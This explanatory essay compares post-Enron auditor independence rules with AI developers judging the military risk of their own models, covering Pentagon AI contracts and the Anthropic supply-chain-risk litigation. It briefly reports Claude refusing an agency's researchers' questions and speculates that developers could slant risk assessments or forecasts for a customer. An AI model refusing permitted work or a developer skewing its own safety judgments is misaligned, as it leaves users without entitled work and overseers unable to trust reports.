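# Auditor independence rules after Enron as a precedent for judging the military risk of AI models

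## The auditor paid by its client and the AI developer that sells to the military

Auditor independence rules limit the ties between an accounting firm and the companies it audits. The United States adopted its strictest version in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed and investors learned how much consulting work its auditor had been selling it. Congress barred audit firms from selling most such services to the companies they audit and created a public board to inspect auditors. Regulators eased some of the rules in 2020 and were weighing further changes in 2026.

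A related problem has since appeared in artificial intelligence. The companies that train the most capable AI models also test them for dangerous abilities and decide whether the results allow a release. In 2025, four of these companies signed contracts with the US military. Like auditors, AI developers have a financial interest in the verdicts they give. But the money comes from different sources, and hardly anyone has worked out what the audit rules would mean for defense sales, so much of the comparison must rest on inference.

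### What an audit is, and who pays for it

In a financial audit, an outside accounting firm examines a company's financial statements, which are the company's own account of what it earned, owns and owes. The auditor's staff test samples rather than recheck every transaction. They ask the bank to confirm the cash balance, compare recorded sales with invoices and shipping papers, watch the stock count, and question managers about estimates, such as how many customers will never pay. The firm then signs an opinion on whether the statements give a fair picture under the accounting rules.

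Shareholders rely on that opinion when they buy or sell, and banks rely on it when they lend. Few of them could inspect the company's ledgers themselves. Companies whose shares trade publicly in the United States must therefore file audited statements with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets.

The company being audited, which accountants call the audit client, pays for the audit, though other people rely on it. This is practical because a large company may have hundreds of thousands of shareholders, each of whom would rather let the others pay. But it gives the auditor a customer whose interests can conflict with those of the audit's readers. An audit firm may lose next year's fee if it refuses to sign, whereas if it signs too easily, the first losses fall on the people who relied on the audit.

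The Supreme Court set out what the auditor owes those strangers in *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984). The Internal Revenue Service wanted an accounting firm's working papers, and the firm wanted them protected as a lawyer's papers are. The Court refused, because a lawyer is the client's advocate and an auditor is not. The Dig's *Auditor independence*, an article in a newsletter about the accounting industry, reproduces the central passage. The justices wrote that the auditor "owes ultimate allegiance to the corporation's creditors and stockholders" and also to the investing public. They said this "public watchdog" function "demands that the accountant maintain total independence from the client at ...", but they did not change the practice of clients paying their auditors.

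Non-audit services are anything an audit firm sells besides audits, such as consulting, tax advice, bookkeeping or the design of computer systems. In 2014 the accounting firm KPMG paid $8.2 million to settle an SEC investigation into whether it had sold bookkeeping and other prohibited services to affiliates of its audit clients, according to The Dig.

Regulators worry about audit firms selling other services to their audit clients partly because of self-review, in which a firm judges its own work. If one employee keeps a client's books and a colleague later audits them, any mistake the colleague finds embarrasses the firm. Even when nobody reviews a colleague's work, every consulting contract adds to what the firm would lose if the client left.

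Auditor independence has two meanings. Independence in fact is actual freedom from bias. A partner who lets a doubtful figure pass because she fears losing the account lacks it, even if nobody finds out. Independence in appearance is freedom from ties that would lead a reasonable outsider to doubt the auditor. EY lacked it when it had a business alliance with PeopleSoft, a software company it also audited. The alliance itself was the offence, and the penalty barred EY from taking on new audit clients for six months. Regulators care about appearances because they can check contracts and shareholdings but cannot observe a partner's motives.

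### How AI developers judge their own models

An AI developer here means a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Before the company releases a new model, its staff carry out a capability assessment, which tests what dangerous things the model can do or help someone do. They may ask it expert questions about growing a pathogen, or have it attack a practice computer network. They may also give one group of people the model and another group only a search engine, and compare how far each gets with a hazardous task. Testers often switch off the model's safeguards first to learn what it could do if someone got around them.

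The developer uses the results to apply its safety framework, its published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. The company might then have to guard the model more tightly against theft, add filters, or hold back the release.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had all published such frameworks by 2025. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI's ability to speed up its own improvement. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covered the same weapons and automated research, as well as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and models that might evade human control. xAI's Risk Management Framework covered loss of control and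 malicious use, including biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. None of the four set a threshold for conventional weapons such as missiles or armed drones. Developers revise these documents often, so the 2026 editions may differ.

In those 2025 versions, each company kept the final judgment for itself. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group made recommendations and the leadership decided, with a board committee overseeing them. Anthropic gave the decision to its chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy. Google relied on internal governance councils. xAI planned to designate internal "risk owners" and was vaguer than the others about who would make the final decision.

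The gap on conventional weapons matters because defense ministries pay for military uplift, the added ability to plan, build or use weapons that a user has with a model compared to without it. If a model helps an intelligence officer sort a day's surveillance images in an hour, the uplift is the time saved and whatever the officer's unit does with it. Safety frameworks treat uplift as a hazard when the user is a terrorist. A developer could have followed its 2025 framework fully without publishing anything on how much its model helps users choose targets for conventional bombs.

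### What the Pentagon bought

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, made its first large purchase from all four developers in the summer of 2025. On July 14, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025), which ran the deal, announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, "each with a $200M ceiling". A ceiling is the most the government may spend under a contract, so the figure doesn't show what any company received. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, reported the same maximum and noted that the Pentagon had not named the missions the work would support.

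The contracts were not public until the news site The Intercept sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act. It received more than 400 pages, many of them heavily blacked out, and described them in September 2026 in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The article is hostile to the arrangement, and The Intercept is separately suing OpenAI over copyright, but the article's main evidence is the government's own documents.

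The companies had agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for uses from logistics to what the documents call "warfighting". An information-sharing clause in all four contracts allowed the Pentagon to give the developers test data drawn from military tasks, briefings on operations and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The developers would brief officials on how their models performed and where the technology was heading, comment on the department's AI strategy, and send engineers and policy staff to simulated crises known as tabletop exercises.

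One item on the list concerns who judges risk. The four developers were to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", which means predicting the dangers that future AI models, including their own, might pose. The reason given in the contracts is that these companies have "a clear vision of the next wave" of the technology and can spare the department a strategic surprise. That is a fair point, since nobody outside a developer knows as much about its unreleased models.

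Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the arrangement is a conflict of interest. She wants independent assessment rather than relying on the companies' word. She also argued that developers' forecasts so far have little evidence behind them and tend to focus on risks that make the forecaster look good, such as an AI arms race. If she is right, a company could bias its forecasts by stressing dangers that make its product look indispensable, as well as by hiding others. This is a critic's judgment of the industry's record, and the released papers include no forecast to check it against.

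The cooperation grew closer in 2026, when the Pentagon moved to put the models on its classified networks. An amendment to OpenAI's contract dated February 27 provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including in "warfighting support settings". The government blacked out all of the amendment's section on "System Oversight". The papers released on Google and xAI contain no such section, but the government had not yet released those companies' classified-network agreements, which may contain one.

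Developers train models to refuse certain requests as a safeguard, and the most disputed document concerns these refusals. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that a version of OpenAI's contract numbered P00003 called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate paper that both sides signed on February 6 indicates that OpenAI accepted the contents of a version with that number.

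OpenAI denies agreeing to the clause. Its spokesperson said that the Pentagon proposed the wording in a draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received is labeled a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the department needed more time to look into it.

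It remains unclear whether OpenAI ever accepted the wording, but the Pentagon almost certainly asked for it, because OpenAI acknowledged the request in its denial. The request matters for capability assessment even if it failed. Developers usually count a model's refusals among the safeguards when they judge it safe to release, so we can infer that a customer who asks for fewer refusals is asking for a different product from the one the developer judged. The released papers don't show whether OpenAI would have reassessed the altered model.

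By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with eight technology companies to run their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026). Hundreds of Google employees had asked their chief executive that week to refuse classified work, partly because harmful uses could go on without their knowledge. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told CNBC that guardrails were "negotiable" with each company, so long as they fitted the government's values and restrictions.

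OpenAI has put its side of that negotiation in writing. After signing its classified-network deal in February, it defended the agreement by listing three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. It claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier classified deployment, including Anthropic's. On July 8, 2026, OpenAI published national security principles in which it promised to preserve "appropriate human judgment and accountability" where the consequences are grave, and attributed its changed approach to developments in AI capabilities, safeguards and foreign threats. OpenAI said the principles apply to both existing and future Pentagon contracts.

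These principles are rules about what a customer may do, not a safety framework. A customer could obey every one of them and still gain a great deal of military uplift, because they set no measure for how much is too much. Their wording also leaves final authority with the state. The company wrote that its role in decisions about AI in national security is to "help inform those decisions, not make them alone". Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes that line. It also reports that the person who leads OpenAI's national security strategic initiatives was previously deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense, which an audit regulator would notice.

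### What happened when a developer held to its limits

Anthropic tested how far a supplier could insist on its own terms. The Pentagon had used its model, Claude, in connection with military operations since 2024, according to the court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The dispute began over a follow-up contract for classified networks. Anthropic wanted it to prohibit mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon replied that defense software must be available for "all lawful purposes", according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

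Anthropic refused to drop its terms. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, summarizes the government's response. On February 27 and March 3, 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, told every federal agency to stop using its products, and banned defense contractors from doing business with it, even on civilian work. A supply chain risk designation lets the government shut a company out of defense contracts on the ground that its products could expose the military to dangers such as spying or sabotage.

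Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two statutes. The company won in California on August 27. The judge called the record behind the designation "slim". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that she found the designation did not meet the terms of the statute at issue and amounted to unconstitutional retaliation against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

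Anthropic lost in Washington, where the federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the second designation on September 25 by two votes to one. The court had already declined in April to suspend that designation while the case went on. In that decision it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

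The majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and it resolved unclear points in the law in the government's favor because national security was at stake. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the evidence that satisfied the majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a potential military operation would breach its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that lives could be lost if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority held that the statute did not require the company to have intended harm. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent, as the California court had under the other law.

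Thayer (2026) makes a serious argument for the Pentagon's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. Thayer objected to the California decision, arguing that a supplier of critical software creates operational uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". A commander needs to know before an operation whether the tools will work. The argument is weakest on evidence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that Anthropic later resolved the refusals the court cited, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

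The September ruling is the latest decision in the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case and that the administration urged the judges on November 18 to refuse. The petition was still pending on November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

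The Pentagon moved work away from Anthropic without waiting for the courts. Michael told reporters in September that about 90 percent of its classified work had already gone to other suppliers, Vincent reported. Meanwhile, a deal announced on October 27 offers civilian agencies at the federal, state and local levels a 40 percent discount on Claude, according to Business Today, but it does not lift the Pentagon's designation.

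The customer treated Anthropic's refusals and limits on use as evidence that it was an unreliable supplier, although a developer can present the same safeguards to the public as evidence of care. The case shows that the commercial pressure is real, and every other developer with a defense contract could see the consequences of Anthropic's position. No source reports that any of them softened a capability assessment as a result, and it would be a guess to say so.

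### Two conflicts that look alike

Before 2002, audit firms sold consulting services to the companies they audited, so a harsh opinion could cost a firm both its audit fee and its consulting fee. If the firm gave up consulting for that client, it became an outsider examining another organization's accounts. It still depended on the client for the audit fee, but it no longer had its own advice to defend.

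An AI developer that sells its model to the Pentagon is selling a third party the same product it assesses. Because the developer built the model, its capability assessment would be self-review even if it had no military customers. Defense sales add a large customer that wants the model to be powerful and compliant.

A developer's bias may also be harder to predict than an auditor's. An audit client nearly always wants a clean opinion, but a developer with a military customer has reason to play down a model's dangers to the public and emphasize the same model's power to the Pentagon. This is an inference from incentives, and none of the released contracts shows a developer slanting its assessment either way. The people who depend on the assessment also differ. Investors who lose money because of a bad audit can sometimes sue the auditor to recover it. Those who would suffer from an underestimate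 of military uplift include people in other countries who have never heard of the company and have no contract with anyone involved.

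## Consulting fees and the Enron audit, up to 2001

### How consulting outgrew the audit

In the 1970s consulting was a sideline for the big American audit firms, and Congress considered limiting it but decided not to. By 1981 management consulting and similar services brought in 13 percent of the largest firms' revenue, and by 1999 about half, or more than $15 billion a year in the United States. Those figures appear in the SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, which explains the rule the agency adopted in November 2000. Between 1993 and 1999 consulting revenue grew by 26 percent a year, compared with 13 percent for tax work and 9 percent for audits.

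Most of this money came from companies that the firm didn't audit. In 1999 the five largest firms, known as the Big Five, earned only a tenth of their revenue from consulting for audit clients, and almost three-quarters of those clients bought no consulting from their auditor. The conflict was concentrated in a minority of clients, but it was growing. Until 1997, no more than 1.5 percent of the Big Five's public audit clients paid their auditor more for consulting than for the audit, but in 1999 the share was 4.6 percent.

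Some firms came to use audits to win other business. Witnesses told the SEC that firms offered cheap audits, sometimes at a loss, to get to know a company and then sell it consulting. The accountants' professional body, the AICPA, published a guide called *Make Audits Pay*, which taught auditors to become "business advisers". It described such an adviser as "a client advocate", a role the Supreme Court had ruled out for auditors in 1984.

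John Coffee, a law professor, told the SEC that four changes since 1994 had also made auditors harder to sue. One of them, a Supreme Court decision that year, ended private lawsuits for helping someone else commit securities fraud. He thought auditors now had more to gain from pleasing managers and less to lose if the accounts turned out to be wrong.

### Levitt's proposal and the rule of November 2000

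Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC from 1993 to 2001, proposed in 2000 to ban auditors from selling certain services to the companies they audit. An SEC review had recently found more than 8,000 violations at PricewaterhouseCoopers of the rules on owning shares in audit clients (Journal of Accountancy, 2000). Those violations did not involve consulting, but they made it harder for the audit firms to argue that they could police themselves.

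The firms fought the plan through Congress as well as at the SEC. The accounting lobby hired Harvey Pitt, a securities lawyer, to argue that the industry should regulate itself. In April the House Commerce Committee, which oversaw the SEC, warned Levitt that it might hold hearings on how his agency supervised accountants. Levitt took this as a threat to the SEC's independence, according to Frontline's *letter from house commerce committee*. In July members of Congress complained in a letter that the proposal "seems hurried" (U.S. Congress, 2000). By October Levitt was writing to the leaders of both chambers to ask them not to intervene (SEC, 2000).

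Enron also lobbied against the proposal, which threatened the sales of its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, wrote to Levitt on September 20, 2000. Frontline reported that David Duncan, the Andersen partner in charge of Enron's audit, had secretly co-written the letter after consulting Andersen's lobbyist.

Opponents of the SEC's rule pointed out that clients had always paid for their audits, and that Congress had accepted this when it chose private auditors over government ones. The SEC replied that tolerating one unavoidable conflict of interest didn't mean approving all others. Opponents also said that nobody had shown that consulting changed an auditor's behavior. The SEC's response to this was weaker. It cited psychological research in which people with a stake in a judgment were biased without noticing, and surveys showing that investors were worried, but it acknowledged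 that scholars disagreed. Palmrose and Saul (2001), in *The Push for Auditor Independence*, presented the rule as an attempt to restructure the accounting profession.

The SEC adopted a compromise on November 15. Mayer Brown's *The SEC's New Rules On Auditor Independence* (2001), a law firm's guide for companies, sets out the terms. With some exceptions, the rule barred auditors from:

- keeping an audit client's books or preparing its financial statements
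- valuing assets where the result would matter to the accounts
- acting as the client's managers or recruiting its staff
- trading its securities, or giving legal services that require admission to a court.

Much of this list repeated standards the profession already had. General management consulting remained legal, and auditors could still design a client's financial computer systems if the client's managers made the important decisions. Auditors could also do up to 40 percent of a client's internal audit work on accounting controls, a cap that did not apply to small companies. Internal audit is a company's own checking through the year, which the outside auditor later relies on.

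Under the new disclosure requirements, each company had to tell its shareholders every year what it had paid its auditor for the audit, for computer systems and for everything else. It also had to state whether its audit committee, the directors who oversee the auditor, had considered whether the other work was compatible with the auditor's independence, but it didn't have to reveal what the committee concluded.

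Most of the rule took effect in February 2001, but the SEC delayed the limits on internal audit and valuation work until August 2002, after Enron had gone bankrupt. Levitt later told Frontline, "That was a compromise that I would not make today." Frontline reported that the pressure on him had included threats to the SEC's budget.

### What Andersen sold to Enron

Enron, a Houston energy company, had become one of the country's largest traders of gas and electricity. It was the seventh largest public company in the United States when it declared bankruptcy on December 2, 2001. Andersen had audited it for 16 years.

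*The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, is the best account of what Enron paid its auditor. It put the total for 2000 at about $52 million, or $1 million a week, with about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Fees for other work had first exceeded the audit fee in 1999. The report cited a fee summary from May 2000 for these figures, which is too early to include a full year's bills, so the exact split is uncertain. The Los Angeles Times' *Enron Was Warned of Violations, Auditor Says* gave a lower total of $47.5 million.

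The investigators didn't break down the $27 million, but they described the other work as internal auditing and consulting. Enron called the combination an "integrated audit". Robert Jaedicke, who chaired its audit committee for more than ten years, thought Enron benefited from having Andersen help design its most complex transactions from the start. Michael Sutton, a former chief accountant of the SEC, told the Senate that the whole arrangement was a "terrible idea".

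Some of those transactions involved partnerships whose debts and losses Enron kept off its books. Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran two investment funds, LJM1 and LJM2, that did business with the company. Another Enron employee, Michael Kopper, ran a partnership called Chewco. Andersen charged Enron $5.7 million for advice on the LJM and Chewco deals, on top of its audit fees. As auditor, it then had to judge whether Enron had accounted for those deals properly.

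The worst of the deals involved four entities called the Raptors. Enron wanted to avoid reporting losses on investments that might fall in value, so it made contracts under which a Raptor would cover those losses. Each Raptor began with $30 million from the fund LJM2, plus Enron stock and rights to Enron stock. Within six months, the Raptor returned LJM2's money with a profit of about $10 million. This left the Raptor with little except claims on Enron's own stock, so it could compensate Enron for any losses only with Enron shares. The inquiry commissioned by Enron's board concluded that the company had been "hedging risk with itself".

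The arrangement could last only while Enron's share price held up. In October 2001, after the price had fallen, Enron closed the Raptors and recorded a loss of about $710 million before tax. It also reduced shareholders' equity, the value left for its owners after debts, by $1.2 billion. In a clear case of self-review, Andersen had recommended the accounting method that this reduction corrected, and later decided that the method was against the rules.

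### The February 2001 meeting and the removal of Carl Bass

Andersen's partners knew that Enron was a risky client. Before a meeting with Enron's audit committee in February 1999, Duncan wrote in his notes that the firm was "on board" with Enron's accounting practices but that "many push limits". The firm put Enron in its highest risk category in both 1999 and 2000. Andersen still gave the company a clean opinion each year, and Enron's directors said they never heard it object to a particular transaction.

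On February 5, 2001, 14 senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. According to an email that one of them, Michael Jones, sent the next day, they were worried about Fastow's conflict of interest and how much he earned from LJM. They also discussed Enron's habit of recording profits at estimated market values, which someone at the meeting called "intelligent gambling". They decided to keep Enron because they believed they had suitable people and procedures to manage the risk.

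The partners also estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year, according to Fox News (2015). Some news reports later treated this forecast as what Enron was already paying. Andersen said the meeting was only its standard annual review of whether to keep the client, as The Independent's *Andersen considered dumping Enron a year ago* reported. That may well be true, but the partners had still discussed the LJM conflict in detail months before investors learned how large it was.

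Carl Bass worked in Andersen's Professional Standards Group, which advised the firm's auditors on difficult accounting questions. He had been warning about Enron since 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999*. In 2000 he questioned a $50 million gain Enron wanted to record on a video deal with Blockbuster. In a February 2000 email, he wrote that he was "still bothered" by one of Enron's partnerships, which he thought had no real substance, CNN/Money (2002) reported.

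The dispute became most serious over the Raptors. Two of the four had run short of money, and Enron wanted to use the other two to cover their losses. Bass and his colleague John Stewart concluded that the rules still required Enron to report each one separately. A standards colleague named Neuhausen testified at Andersen's trial in 2002 that Duncan's team went ahead regardless. Fox News reported his testimony and Bass's statement that he had lost an earlier assignment at an Enron subsidiary because the company found him "too rule-oriented".

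Enron complained about Carl Bass, and Andersen took him off its work for the company in March 2001. That date comes from the Senate investigators, who had Andersen's documents; some reports say 2000. According to Fox News, an Andersen executive's handwritten notes include the line "Client sees need to replace Carl". Enron's directors told the Senate that nobody had informed them.

The Texas accountancy board later took away Bass's license after finding that he had violated professional standards in his audit work. He was still fighting the decision in January 2011, when the Associated Press' *Accountants, Texas Board Still at Odds Over Enron* reported that many accountants regarded him as a hero.

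### How much Enron mattered, and to whom

Joseph Berardino, Andersen's chief executive, answered the charge that Enron's fees had bought its auditor by pointing to how small they were. In a television interview quoted by CFO, a magazine for finance executives, he said Andersen was "a $10 billion organization" and Enron was "a fraction of 1 percent of our fees". His arithmetic was right, since $52 million is about 0.5 percent of $10 billion, and even the hoped-for $100 million would have been only 1 percent. A firm would lose far more by giving up its reputation than it would gain from fees that small.

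But Duncan and his team in Houston ran the Enron audit, not the firm as a whole. The team existed because of Enron. The Senate investigators' discussion of Andersen's independence includes no figure for the Houston office's revenue or Duncan's pay, so we can only illustrate Enron's share of the office's revenue with hypothetical figures. Enron's fees would be a tenth of that revenue if the office brought in $520 million a year, and a fifth if it brought in $260 million. Duncan's main job was serving Enron, so losing the account could have meant losing that job.

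The SEC had made this argument in general terms a year before Enron collapsed. It cited studies suggesting that a partner and a local office can gain more by giving in to a client than they stand to lose, because the fees go mainly to them while the whole firm shares the damage to its reputation. The same may be true of AI developers, though this is an inference. A Pentagon contract could be a small part of a developer's revenue and still matter a great deal to the people who negotiate it or who judge whether the model is safe to sell.

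### Did the consulting fees bend the audit?

Several facts support the view that consulting fees influenced Andersen's audit of Enron. Andersen earned more from its other work for Enron than from the audit, and it expected its total fees to grow. It was paid to advise on Enron's partnerships and then approved accounts that depended on that advice. Its partners described Enron's accounting as risky among themselves while signing clean opinions, and the firm removed an internal critic after Enron complained. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), written for Enron's board, concluded that Andersen did not appear to have met its professional responsibilities.

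Andersen rejected that conclusion. Berardino told Congress, "I do not believe the fees we received compromised our independence." Accountancy Age's *Andersen Statement, 2 February 2002* (2002) records that the firm responded to the board's inquiry by blaming Enron's executives and directors for the bad business decisions that brought the company down. Andersen also dismissed the inquiry as "nothing more than a self-review". This complaint had some basis, since one of the inquiry's three members, Herbert Winokur, had chaired the Enron finance committee that considered the Raptors.

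A more serious difficulty is that the audit fee could explain much of the same behavior. Without any consulting work, Andersen would still have had $25 million a year to lose, and Enron could still have threatened to hire another auditor unless Andersen removed Bass. When a senator asked Jaedicke whether he had ever known an auditor to admit to being too close to management, he said no, and added, "They would not last very long if they did that." The same would be true of a firm that only did audits.

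The advice on the partnerships is also hard to classify. Companies routinely ask their auditors how to account for an unusual deal, and such advice doesn't clearly fall under any of the services banned in November 2000. A ban on general consulting might have stopped Andersen from doing Enron's internal audits but left it free to advise on the Raptors. The Senate subcommittee seems to have noticed this gap, because it recommended barring auditors from auditing their own work as well as from consulting.

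Weak accounting rules explain only part of what happened. An Enron official's notes from a 2001 Andersen presentation record that the rules had "not kept up" with the company's practices in a number of areas. When rules are vague, an honest auditor can approve something that later looks absurd. But on the Raptors, Bass and Stewart found a clear enough answer, and Duncan's team ignored it. Andersen eventually decided that its own method for the Raptors had broken existing rules.

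The remaining explanation is poor judgment. Neuhausen testified that Duncan "pushed to excess on aggressive interpretation", and some partners may have trusted clever people at a widely admired company. But this explanation doesn't rule out the influence of fees. An auditor who wants to keep a client may sincerely come to believe the client's arguments, and the documents would look the same whether or not fees had influenced the auditor's judgment.

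There is strong evidence that Andersen reviewed its own work and that Enron could get a critic removed, but much weaker evidence on whether the $27 million in non-audit fees did more harm than the $25 million in audit fees. Enron's case alone can't settle that question, because nobody knows how Andersen would have audited the company without the consulting work. Researchers later tried to answer it by comparing many companies that bought different amounts of non-audit work from their auditors.

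### The prosecution of Andersen

The criminal case against Andersen concerned shredded documents. The SEC contacted Enron about its accounts on October 17, 2001. According to Andersen, Duncan called a meeting six days later to organize an "expedited effort to dispose of Enron-related documents". The firm fired him in January. Sources told CNN/Money (2002) that Michael Odom, a risk management partner responsible for the Houston office, supported Duncan's account that the destruction followed an email from Andersen's head office.

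Federal prosecutors announced an indictment of Andersen itself for obstruction of justice on March 14, 2002, and Berardino resigned that month. According to Frontline's introduction to an interview with Berardino, Andersen had asked Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, to help turn it into an audit-only firm, but clients were leaving too quickly for the plan to work. A Houston jury convicted the firm in June, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies.

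Some people thought the prosecution was unjust. Morrison, a retired accountant who had begun her career at Andersen, argued that the staff had destroyed duplicates and old papers before the SEC issued any subpoena to the firm (Morrison, 2004). In 2005, when Andersen had almost no business left, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the trial judge's instructions had allowed the jury to convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong. The justices did not rule on the quality of the Enron audit.

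## The Sarbanes-Oxley bans of 2002 and the SEC rules of 2003

The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 107–204* (2002), the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, became law on July 30, 2002, about a month before Andersen gave up its last public audits. Section 201 adopted most of the SEC's November 2000 list of restricted services. The SEC then rewrote its rules to match and removed several exceptions that had survived the earlier compromise.

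Congress gave the SEC 180 days to write the rules. The SEC voted to adopt them on January 22, 2003, and they took effect on May 6, although audit firms had another year to finish banned work under existing contracts. The SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* (2003) gives the reasons for each rule and responds to comments on the draft from companies, investors and accounting firms.

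### The principles behind the list

Section 201 names eight kinds of service that an accounting firm may not provide to a public company while auditing it. A ninth item lets the PCAOB, the audit oversight board that the Act created, ban others. The board can also exempt a particular firm or transaction if it finds that doing so serves the public and is consistent with protecting investors.

The SEC based its restrictions largely on three principles: an auditor may not act as the client's management, audit its own work, or act as the client's advocate. In a summary on Mondaq, the law firm Kilpatrick Stockton listed a fourth, that an auditor may not promote the client's shares. The SEC treated such promotion as a kind of advocacy, so both lists forbid the same things.

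None of these principles concerns how much the client pays. A firm could break them with a $5,000 bookkeeping job, or comply with them while selling the same client millions of dollars of tax advice.

### Services that make auditors check their own work

Five of the bans mainly prevent self-review. The first is on bookkeeping, which includes keeping the client's accounting records and preparing the financial statements it files with the SEC. The SEC argued that a firm that found an error in its own bookkeeping would have reason to keep quiet, because reporting it could lose the firm the bookkeeping contract and make it easier to sue. The ban also rests on a second principle, that auditors shouldn't do management's job. The old rule let auditors keep a client's books in emergencies and for some foreign operations, but the new one doesn't.

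SEC staff have since read the ban broadly. The SEC's *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence* (2017), a set of staff answers last updated in 2019, states that even giving a client templates for its financial statements counts as taking part in preparing them.

The second ban covers designing or installing financial information systems, the software that collects the figures behind the accounts. If the software produces wrong figures, an auditor whose firm installed it has to report the firm's own mistake. Such work was still legal in 2000, but the 2003 rule ended that allowance. Auditors may still work on systems unrelated to the accounts.

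The third banned service is valuation work, which includes appraisals, fairness opinions and contribution-in-kind reports. An appraisal estimates the value of something such as a building or a newly acquired business. A fairness opinion is a judgment, given to a company, on whether the price in a deal is adequate. Some foreign laws require a contribution-in-kind report when someone pays for shares with property instead of cash. An auditor who made the forecasts behind a valuation may be unable to question them later. But the auditor can use its own specialists to check a valuation produced by the client or another firm, and it can value assets purely for tax purposes.

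The fourth banned service is actuarial work, which means estimating distant obligations such as pensions and insurance claims. The old rule covered little beyond insurance companies' reserves, but the new one covers any such amount in a client's accounts. The auditor may explain the methods and assumptions to the client, but someone else must calculate the figure.

The fifth ban stops an auditor from taking over a client's internal audit, as Andersen did at Enron. An outside auditor that relies on internal auditors from its own firm is relying on its own work, and becomes part of the controls it is supposed to judge. The SEC withdrew the partial permission it had given in 2000, including the exemption for small companies. An auditor may still review parts of the client's business unrelated to accounting.

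All five bans have the same exception. An audit firm may do the work if it is reasonable to conclude that the firm won't have to audit the results. This might apply when one investment fund owns two companies that operate separately and the firm audits only one of them. The SEC presumes that the exception doesn't apply, and its staff have rejected the argument that the work concerns a subsidiary too small to matter, because deciding that a subsidiary is too small to examine is itself an audit judgment.

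### Services that make the auditor a manager or an advocate

An auditor may not serve as a client's director, officer or employee, even temporarily, or make decisions or supervise staff for the client. It also may not recruit the client's executives, negotiate their pay, check their references or recommend one candidate over another. The SEC reasoned that a firm would be reluctant to report that a finance chief it had chosen was doing the job badly.

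Auditors may not design a client's internal controls, but they may recommend improvements to them. Internal controls are procedures that prevent or catch errors, such as requiring a second person to approve large payments. The SEC allowed recommendations because auditors find weaknesses in the controls during the audit, and investors benefit if the client fixes them. Recommending and designing are hard to separate in practice, because a detailed enough recommendation is close to a design.

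The remaining bans concern advocacy. An audit firm may not act as a client's broker, investment adviser or investment banker. If a firm advises investors to buy a client's shares and then finds an error in the client's accounts, correcting the error could lower the share price and show that the firm's advice was bad.

The ban on legal services covers anything that only a licensed lawyer may do. Lawyers have a duty to pursue their client's interests, and the SEC cited the Supreme Court's 1984 decision that auditors must not be advocates. Under the ban on expert services, an auditor may not use its expertise to support a client's side in a lawsuit or government investigation, even behind the scenes for the client's lawyers. It may testify about the facts of its own work. The client's audit committee may also ask it to investigate suspected false accounting, and if a lawsuit begins during the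 investigation, the auditor can finish as long as the company's lawyers don't direct the work.

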